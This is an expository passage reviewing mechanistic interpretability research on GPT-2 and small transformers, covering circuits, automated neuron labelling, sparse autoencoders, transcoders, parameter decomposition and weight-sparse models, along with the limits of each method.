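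A detailed explanation of how a model predicts a single pronoun can be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traced another language model's prediction of "her" in "The princess lost her crown" to 150 small pieces of its weight matrices. The full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. With those 150 pieces kept and the others disturbed in a deliberately harmful way, the probability was 0.443, so the 150 pieces left out some of the relevant computation.

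*Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, by Gould, Ho and colleagues, reports that two heads are mostly responsible for continuing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday", and that the result extends to months and numbers. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) studies a circuit for verb endings.

Recent work on negation is less convincing. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, compared 12,000 pairs of sentences with and without words such as "not" and "never", and concluded that a few heads in layers 4 to 6 handle negation. Disabling these heads raised the team's score, which they interpreted as reduced sensitivity to negation. They then inserted the heads' outputs from the sentences without negation, a test they called a rescue, and the score rose further. On a second dataset, disabling the heads lowered the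 score slightly. Disabling random heads had almost no effect, so the chosen heads do influence the score, but an effect that changes direction between datasets is poor evidence for a negation circuit.

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, found the strongest effects of simple negation elsewhere, in the last layer. Hatua studied sentiment by patching whole layers and did not identify any heads or neurons. Layers 0 to 3 responded to individual positive and negative words, as Hatua had predicted, but all three predictions about how the model takes context into account failed. Hatua measured sentiment with a separate classifier attached to GPT-2's final layer, so the results depend partly on what that classifier detects. They don't directly contradict Al Mofael and colleagues, who measured next-token probabilities.

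### Adding up the coverage

Four of these studies list the heads in their circuits, which makes it possible to count how much of GPT-2 small they reach.

| Circuit | Heads listed | Heads not in a row above |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 26 | 26 |
| Years (longer version) | 10 | 7 |
| Acronyms | 8 | 2 |
| Pronouns | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 49 | 39 |

The 39 different heads, which include head 10.7, are 27% of the model's 144. Even if researchers understood all 39 completely, they would understand only about 6% of the model's parameters.

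The number of neurons covered depends on whether we count every neuron in the circuit or only those described individually. The longer year circuit includes eight of the twelve MLPs, which contain two thirds of the model's 36,864 neurons. Hanna and colleagues described only ten neurons individually, or about one in 3,700.

Knowing a head's role in one circuit doesn't mean understanding the whole head. Head 9.9 copies names in one circuit and letters in another, and head 8.11 carries both years and letters. Each study explains one of these uses, and nobody knows how many more there are. A newly found circuit may therefore add few new heads, as the acronym circuit did, and still reveal something new about known ones.

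The percentages also can't be added up, because none of them is a share of GPT-2 as a whole. The 87% for the name circuit is a share of the difference between two scores, the 89% for the year circuit is a share of a difference in probabilities, and the 76.9% for head 10.7 is a share of one head's effect. The first two also apply only to sentences researchers wrote from templates, and such sentences are a tiny part of what people write.

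The number of papers is no better a measure, because many reuse the same tasks. *IBCircuit* (2026) reused the name and year tasks so that its search method could be compared with earlier ones, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) tested the year task again with distracting phrases added. Such papers improve the methods without covering more of the model's behaviour.

To measure how much of GPT-2 people understand, researchers would have to put all their explanations into the model at once and test it on ordinary text. One sentence can contain names, years and an acronym, and testing the three circuits separately does not show whether the explanations still work when all three circuits use the same heads at once.

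## Attempts to explain every neuron and feature in GPT-2

GPT-2's neurons are easy to list, although nobody has a list of everything the model does. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, then the company's best model, to write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They published every explanation with a score for how well it explained the neuron.

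### How GPT-4 labelled the neurons

The procedure had three steps for each neuron:

1. GPT-4 reads the text that activates the neuron most strongly and writes an explanation, such as "days of the week". According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023), the team ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the top five for each neuron.
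2. GPT-4 sees only the explanation and some text, and guesses how active the neuron will be at each token.
3. A program compares the guesses with the neuron's real activity. The score is the correlation between the two, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the guesses are useless.

The team also tried a stricter score, for which they put the guesses into the model in place of the neuron's real activity:

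ablation score = 1 − (change in predictions with guessed activity) / (change in predictions with average activity)

This is close to the test of feature quality that Leo Gao, a member of the team, later proposed as a standard for full understanding. But it required a lot of computation, so the team relied mostly on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024).

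OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations scored at least 0.8, which is well under 1%. It described most of these well-explained neurons as "not very interesting". The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and the average in layer 10, for example, was 0.147. Scores were generally lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI tried the method on larger models. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but writing one for every neuron by hand would have been impractical.

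The team acknowledged the method's limits. Some neurons may behave in ways that no short description can capture. More importantly, an explanation covers only when a neuron is active, not what causes the activity or how it affects the rest of the model. One neuron that responds to full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, while another might help count sentences, but both would get the same explanation. Because an explanation describes only a correlation, it could also fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

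### An audit of the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. They collected sentences with words that fitted each explanation, and other sentences with words that activated the neuron. On average, only 64% of the words that fitted the explanation activated the neuron, and the explanation covered only 50% of the words that activated it. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

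These explanations could score highly because the score used only ten excerpts, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". A random excerpt hardly ever contains "2001", so the mistake probably won't lower the score. Among the 300 explanations, those with higher scores were not more accurate.

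Huang and colleagues also checked whether the explanations help find a concept in the model. They took the 16 neurons whose explanations best matched a concept and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of their activity, to detect the concept. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.73. A probe trained on 16 random neurons from the same layer scored 0.69, so the explanations helped very little.

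Finally, they tested whether the model uses the neurons as the explanations suggest. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activity of a supposed "years" neuron with its activity on a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. They found no evidence that any neuron carried the concept in its explanation.

### Why neurons resist labels

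Better explanations might not have helped much, because of superposition. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent three features of a text: A means that it is in French, B that it is about golf, and C that it is computer code. It can't give each feature its own neuron, but it can give each one a direction in the plane, 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

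When one feature is present, the activity of the two neurons matches that feature's direction. When several are present, the activity is the sum of their directions. A later component checks for a feature by multiplying each neuron's activity by the corresponding entry in the feature's direction and adding the products.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
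|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later component ignores negative readings, it detects a single feature perfectly. When two features are present, it detects only those two, at half strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, as is the case for golf, French and code.

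Neither neuron has a sensible label, though. Neuron 1 has an activation of 1 for French and −0.5 for both golf and code. The layer represents all three features clearly, but someone who studies one neuron at a time will see only an odd mixture. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A real layer has thousands of neurons, which leaves room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap.

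Bills and colleagues found some evidence that directions are easier to explain than neurons. They started with random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted them to fit GPT-4's explanations better. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. But the procedure selected for directions that are easy to explain, and these may not be the ones the model uses.

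### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that looks for such directions without using explanations. It takes a list x of activity from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of feature directions dᵢ:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The number fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, is how active feature i is on this text, and b is a constant. The autoencoder usually has many more features than x has numbers. A common version learns the features and their directions by minimizing

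(distance between x and the sum)² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could reproduce x from a large mix of features that would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder understate the strength of features. In the example with two neurons, a text in French gives x = (1, 0), and the ideal answer is feature A at strength 1, but the total is lowest at strength 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder uses a strength of 0.9, so it makes an error of 0.1 even when it has found exactly the right direction. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a larger error.

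*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* applied this method to the attention heads in all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, with one autoencoder per layer. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active at a time, depending on the layer. The researchers inspected 30 random features in each layer and judged 80% of them interpretable, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in several early layers. Some features tracked the topic of a text, and others were active on text inside a question.

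The researchers examined all 144 heads by looking at the ten features that each head contributed to most. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90% of the heads do several unrelated jobs. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits in patterns such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and helps complete links that begin with "pic.twitter.com/". They confirmed this without the autoencoder by showing that disabling 10.2 damaged both tasks more than disabling any other head in layer 10.

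Wang and colleagues had shown that the name circuit relies on the position of the repeated name, but did not know how the model represents that position. In layer 5, the autoencoder found three features that mattered for the task, and they seemed to depend on whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and". The researchers tested this by changing the names, adding text at the beginning and adding more text between the two mentions. When they inserted the induction layers' output from these altered sentences, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, compared with 43% when the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside". So the model represents the name's position by which side of "and" it was on, rather than simply by whether it was the first or second name.

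This is the most useful result sparse autoencoders have produced on GPT-2 small's attention layers, because the researchers could confirm it by other means. They left much of the model unexplained, including what determines where the heads attend, and they judged for themselves which features were interpretable.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with an open model would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Money is therefore no longer the main obstacle to labelling all of GPT-2. It is harder to establish whether the features are the right things to label.

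### Transcoders and the year task

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder describes the computation of an MLP by using the MLP's input to predict its output as a sum of a few features. Each feature reads from one direction and writes to another, so researchers can follow how one feature affects the next, which is much harder with ordinary neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to the outputs of all later MLPs.

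In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested a cross-layer transcoder on how GPT-2 small compares years, which it does mostly with its MLPs. The transcoder had 589,824 features, or 49,152 per layer, compared with 3,072 neurons in each MLP. About 79 features were active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means that GPT-2 with its MLPs replaced by the transcoder predicted the same token as the original 59% of the time.

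The researchers chose the most influential features on a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then varied the start year. Many of the features were clearly relevant, and the team found them without the laborious patching experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed. But the details were messy:

| What the feature does | When it does it |
|---|---|
| Raises years above 12, and especially above 60 | After almost any start year, so it can favour 62 after 90 |
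| Raises years from about 10 to 30 | Only after start years from 6 to 14 |
| Raises years around 11 | Only after 11 |
| Raises low years and lowers high ones | Only after start years below 27 |
| Raises even years and lowers odd ones | After odd start years |

The feature for even years was also active at "and" in "pros and cons", so the researchers suggested that it represents opposites in general. They based this on only a few examples.

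Several features look like entries in a lookup table, each covering a small range of start years. Hanna and colleagues had suspected the MLPs might contain such a table. But the transcoder may have created the narrow features itself by splitting up a more general mechanism. The team acknowledged that choosing features on one prompt could also have brought in irrelevant ones. The test therefore doesn't settle how GPT-2 compares years.

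### Features that split or change between runs

A transcoder or sparse autoencoder with room for more features may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for dates might become separate features for dates in news reports, legal documents and sports results. In the extreme case, the transcoder or autoencoder could use a separate feature for every text it has seen, memorizing the data without learning anything about the model.

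*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, another Goodfire project, measured feature splitting in a small language model. When the researchers increased the size of their transcoders from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion. A comparison of the features' directions confirmed that most of the growth came from splitting rather than from new discoveries. There is thus no natural point at which the list of features is complete.

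The features an autoencoder finds also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. Autoencoders with a newer design that allows a fixed number of active features shared fewer than those trained with the penalty described above. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way to divide up the model's activity but not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

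More recent work makes this less worrying. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that reappear in every run carry most of the information that matters for predictions. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or punctuation. They may still reflect something real, because autoencoders can find the same small group of directions but divide it into features differently, just as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. For these parts of the model, labeling the whole group would be more sensible than labeling each feature.

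Another common complaint is that simpler methods often work just as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders in 2025, partly because linear probes did better in its tests. Probes can't discover unexpected concepts because they need labelled examples, but where they perform better, a more complicated method is hard to justify.

### Splitting the weights

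Some researchers think the problem is the focus on activity. Different parts of a network may use the same activity in different ways. One circuit might use the activity at "Warsaw" to recall facts about that city, while another uses only the information that it is a capital in Europe. A list of cities suits the first circuit and a list of attributes suits the second, but a single set of features has to be one or the other. A transcoder also has a different structure from the MLP it imitates, so it may produce the right output in a different way. Splitting up the weights avoids this, because the pieces add up to the original network.

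The first version of this approach, from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), was too expensive and too sensitive to its settings for anything but tiny networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction, v, in its input list and writes one direction, u, to its output. Training aims to make only a few pieces necessary for any given text. A helper network predicts which pieces are needed, and removing the rest should not change the model's output.

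*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) tried this on GPT-2 small, using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". It found 96 active pieces. Two pieces in the first MLP were active only on Bryant's name, and suppressing them made "basketball" much less likely without much effect on unrelated facts. Suppressing a piece for "Woods" did the same for "golf", but GPT-2 still named Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. The model evidently stores the link from Woods to golf separately from the link from golf to Woods. With so few sentences, though, the method can easily produce pieces that the original model doesn't use, and Christensen and Smith had to change the training to discourage this.

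*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* extended the method to a whole language model in April 2026. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. The researchers split its 24 main weight matrices into about 10,000 pieces that were in use, of which about 205 were necessary at each token. They also made the test harder by having an adversary search, during training, for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal did the most damage. This prevents the method from using a separate piece for each text, because leaving in the pieces for other texts would ruin the output. When the researchers gave the method room for more pieces, the number in use stayed about the same, so the splitting seen in transcoders did not occur.

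Some of the pieces raise doubts about the usual labelling of attention heads. The model has a head that mostly attends to the previous token, as head 4.11 does in GPT-2 small. But the researchers traced this to a pair of pieces that extend across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution stopped all these heads from attending to recent tokens. If GPT-2 works the same way, some of its heads may have no separate role to explain.

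The method is far from finished. When the adversary took 20 steps to find a harmful combination, the model's predictions changed moderately, but with 160 steps they became useless. The team isn't sure how well a good decomposition needs to resist such an adversary, since a strong one can exploit noise that never matters in practice. The team also traced which pieces influence one another but didn't work out the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone.

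In a practical test, they rewrote one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with "o", as in ":o". They chose this task because it looked easy for their method. The edit worked, but a standard fine-tuning method with 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects. With only ten examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the hand edit near the emoticons but more in other text.

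*Weights Read and Write Features*, published in September 2026, combines the two approaches. It ties each piece of a weight matrix to the activity features that the piece reads or writes, which narrows the many possible ways to split the matrix. It also trains each matrix using a local signal as well as the model's final output. This made the method practical for Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The researchers also used the method to find the individual pieces of weight behind the heads in the name circuit.

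AI models may soon do some of this work directly. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes a paper by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, read a network's weights as plain text and worked out how to change them. Willison tried one of the paper's examples with a much smaller model. The approach is far from working on GPT-2, whose 124 million weights would fill hundreds of thousands of pages.

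### Why 95% of the loss recovered is not 95% understood

Papers on sparse autoencoders often report that their features recover 80% or 95% of the loss. To measure this, researchers replace the activity in one part of the model with the autoencoder's version and see how much worse the predictions become:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with replacement − original loss) / (loss with the part set to zero − original loss)

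For the attention layers of GPT-2 small, the figures ranged from 76% to 99%. They sound high because they are relative to a damaged model. Each figure also comes from replacing only one layer, and replacing all twelve at once could do much more harm.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* used a more demanding measure, which was how far through its training the original model was when it had the same loss as the replacement. The table compares the two measures for the paper's decomposition. The figure for loss recovered assumes that a completely broken model would guess evenly among all the tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8.

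| Version of the model | Loss | Loss recovered | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
| All pieces kept | 2.72 | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Unnecessary pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 98.4% | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 97.2% | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2% | 8.0% |

The last version recovers 96% of the loss but performs no better than the original model did after 8% of its training. The two figures differ because a language model improves very quickly at first, when it learns which words are common and which often occur together. Most of its training goes into much smaller improvements, which is when the more interesting abilities appear. The same is true of larger models. According to the team, when OpenAI's autoencoder was applied to a single layer of GPT-4, the model performed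 only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute, even though the autoencoder had 16 million features.

Comparing GPT-2 models also shows why the share of loss recovered isn't the share of a model understood. Judging by perplexity on Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 small recovers roughly 90% of GPT-2 XL's improvement in loss, again measured against guessing every token with equal probability. If recovering 90% of the improvement meant understanding 90% of the model, someone who understood GPT-2 small would already understand most of GPT-2 XL, including whatever it can do that the small one can't.

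Researchers including Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris debated what follows from this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue. The sceptical argument was that an explanation of GPT-4 would perform no better than GPT-3.5 if it recovered less than about 98% of GPT-4's improvement over a simple count of words and word pairs. Such an explanation might leave out exactly the abilities that make GPT-4 more dangerous, so ambitious interpretability would need to recover something like 99%. The 98% figure was a rough estimate, but the argument does not depend on the exact number.

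The sceptics also doubted familiar labels such as "French neuron". A model may have several neurons that respond to French text, and they can't all have the same function. The label describes what they have in common but leaves out what makes each one useful.

The more optimistic side replied that a partial explanation can still be useful. The important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may be concentrated in a few places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right, and researchers could study those directly. Some of the missing performance may also come from the test, since replacing a component can disturb the rest of the model even if the explanation is correct. They thought 99% was unrealistic for a network full of small rules of thumb that interact in untidy ways. The two sides did not reach agreement. The objection about dangerous abilities matters less for GPT-2, but understanding it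 fully still requires explaining the last few per cent.

Recovering 100% of the loss would not be enough to show that GPT-2 is fully understood. The measure shows only how well a set of parts reproduces the model, whether or not anyone knows what the parts do, so GPT-2's own neurons recover all of the loss.

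## Transformers trained with mostly zero weights so that people can read them

Researchers have looked for readable parts among the neurons, features and pieces of weight matrices of networks that weren't built to be read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead tried to build readable networks by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. In GPT-2 small, every MLP neuron reads all 768 numbers in the residual stream and writes to all of them. In the new models, a neuron reads and writes to only a few, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many places.

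### Training and pruning

The models resemble GPT-2 in design, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They learned to predict Python code that OpenAI's GPT-4 models had generated. After each training step, the program kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. It kept fewer as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough.

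Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. The pruning program gives every node an on/off switch and learns which switches to turn off, with a penalty for wrong answers and another for every node it keeps. The target loss is 0.15, which means the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86%.

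A node here is a single neuron, a channel (one number in an attention head's query, key or value), or a place where a layer reads or writes one number in the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The parts of the name circuit in GPT-2 small, by contrast, are whole attention heads.

To test a circuit, the team replaced every node outside it with that node's average over the whole training data. This is stricter than the test of the name circuit, which used averages from similar sentences. When the team instead removed only the circuit, the model did badly on the task.

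### How one model closes a string

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The model's circuit for this has four steps:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP read the token. One gives a positive signal for either kind of mark. The other gives a positive signal for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
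2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value.
3. At the last token before the string closes, the head's query is positive. It matches the key at the opening mark, so the head attends there and ignores the text in between.
4. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

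The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components are the two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel. Together these have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. With so few connections to check, Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could find the circuit from the weights without having the task in mind.

They also looked at these components on ordinary code. The number that the head writes to the residual stream is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere, although they chose this node because it was unusually clear. The head's query seemed to be the same at every token. Fixing it at a constant value did about 18% as much damage to the model's predictions on all its training data as removing it, so "constant" is a good but inexact description. A constant query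 also carries no information about when a string should end, so the circuit explains which quotation mark the model chooses but not why it closes the string at that point.

### Counting brackets and tracking variables

The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Two of the circuits were less tidy than the third.

| Task | Main components | Edges to the rest of the model | State of the explanation |
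|---|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right mark | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 | Complete for the task |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 6 channels | 283 | Simplified by hand |
| Recall whether a variable holds a set or a string | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 | Partial |

In the bracket task, the model has to close a simple list with "]" and a list inside another list with "]]". One head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the tokens so far. A later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. To get this short description, the researchers left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 edges. After checking that these parts were mostly redundant, they adjusted the strength of some remaining nodes to compensate.

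The description predicts that the model will make mistakes on very long nested lists, because the signal becomes too weak as the list grows. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. As predicted, the full model closed long nested lists with a single bracket. The researchers could also make it close a simple list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. This is good evidence that the circuit describes the full model, because the researchers used the circuit to work out how the model would fail on code outside the task.

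### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary dense model, which has no forced zeros. The two models predicted code about equally well, but the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks.

For a model of a given total size, making more of the weights zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. The team could improve both by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, because each neuron then has fewer connections and the model has more freedom in choosing them. But they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters. Training on more text generally improved predictions but made circuits larger, which is a bad sign for anyone hoping to reach GPT-2's level this way.

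Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights don't form the dense blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion on other work. Gao and colleagues think that even specialized chips could not close the gap, so they don't expect anyone to build the most capable models this way. A model of GPT-2's ability is a more realistic target, since GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

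### The parts outside the circuits

Finding a few readable circuits doesn't mean the whole model is readable. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao warned that neurons and connections picked at random are "not nearly as interpretable" as those in the chosen circuits. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

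In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured how large these parts are. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLPs and removed each one to see where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed rules for where the weight matters, such as "the current token is 200, 201 or 202". To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere, restored it only where the rule applied, and calculated the share of the loss recovered, a measure also used to test sparse autoencoders.

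For a rule to count as good, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all tokens and keep working on text the language model had not seen.

In Gao's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had such a rule. In a pair of models trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, the figure was 0.4%. Sparse training helps a great deal, but 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao's model still had no short rule that passed. The test is also fairly lenient, because a rule only has to specify when a weight matters, not what it does.

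### Circuits that pruning invents

A more serious criticism is that pruning may produce circuits that don't reflect how the original model works. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits than dense models. Drori then used the pruning program to search for a circuit that the original model could not contain. The circuit had to predict "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same words about Leo. The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

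Pruning can also change how a model does a real task. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name to choose the pronoun, but in the pruned model the same head attended equally to every token. Some nodes also changed meaning, such as one that was active on male names in the full model and on female names in the pruned one.

Drori also used a simplified version of the name task, with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right answer 81% of the time. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits got nearly every same-gender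 sentence wrong, so they relied on the second name.

A researcher working on parameter decomposition suggested one explanation in reply: removing thousands of nodes has many side effects, and the program can choose removals whose side effects happen to produce the right answer. The researcher proposed letting an adversary decide which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to remove, as the decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does.

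These results don't refute Gao's three hand-checked circuits. Drori replaced nodes with zeros instead of averages because this gave smaller circuits. He later thought averages might have been more faithful, but with them even choosing "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes. Gao's bracket circuit also has independent support, since it correctly predicted the full model's mistakes. The finding that circuits were 16 times smaller is less secure, because it depends on automatic pruning across all the tasks. Drori suggested repeating the comparison with a pruning method that also checks faithfulness. Gao and colleagues had already said that their circuits were not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In early tests, replacing irrelevant nodes with random values from the training data disrupted circuits much more than replacing them with averages.

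### From an interpretable GPT-1 to an interpretable GPT-2

Gao hopes to extend the approach in stages. Researchers would first design better measures of interpretability and use them to improve sparse models until they had a fully understood model about as capable as GPT-1, GPT-2's 2018 predecessor. They would then look for patterns that recur throughout that model and use them to design a more efficient method for building an interpretable model at GPT-2's level. The original, less efficient method would therefore have to work only once, at a small scale. In the forum post announcing the sparse models, Gao describes the eventual aim as a fully interpretable model of perhaps GPT-3's ability, which could help in developing a general theory of cognition.

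The models of November 2025 fell far short of the first stage. They had learned only Python, with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens and inputs of at most 256 tokens, both much smaller than GPT-2's. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviours would be extremely large and that people might need automated help to understand them. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

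Even if the plan succeeded, an interpretable GPT-2 would be a new network with GPT-2's abilities. It would show one way to predict text that well, and people could use it in place of the original. But GPT-2 itself might use a different method. Networks that perform equally well often work differently inside, as GPT-2 small and the Stanford models did on the name task.

Gao accepts part of this objection. Gao points out that sparse circuits handle behaviours roughly as complex as the name task with half a dozen channels and neurons instead of dozens of whole heads. Gao admits the comparison is awkward because the sparse models were new, but guesses that the method could be extended to existing models.

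There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Sparse models and dense models of similar ability both make mistakes on very long nested lists, so they may count brackets in a similar way. They also tend to find the same tokens hard to predict. This correlation is about as strong as the one between two dense models with different random starting weights. But two such dense models can use different mechanisms, so the correlation is weak evidence that sparse and dense models use the same ones.

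### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to a particular dense one by training the sparse model together with bridges. A bridge is a pair of simple maps. One turns the dense model's activity at some point into the sparse model's activity at the same point, and the other does the reverse. Each attention and MLP block has a bridge before it. Training rewards accurate maps, and also requires that a run that starts in one model and switches to the other at a bridge give nearly the same predictions as the dense model.

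They tested this on a four-layer dense model trained on Python code. They gave the sparse model a prompt with a double-quoted string and calculated how the activity of its channel for quotation mark type would change if the mark were single. They then used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activity and added it there. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

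The other test used code ending in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, whereas "while True" should be followed by a colon. The researchers changed a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "if" and "while". The dense model became more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker.

Both results show that a readable channel in the sparse model can lead to a direction that matters in the dense one. They don't show that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark in the same steps, and the researchers picked both channels by hand. Training covered only runs that cross between the models once. Four layers have eight blocks, so sparse and dense blocks can be combined in 256 ways. If predictions stayed the same for all 256 on all kinds of text, the sparse model would be a much better explanation of the dense one, though each pair of matching blocks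 could still work differently inside.

Gao and colleagues suggest the more modest step of training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as text where a model refuses a request. This would take less compute, but for GPT-2 it would again explain one behaviour at a time.

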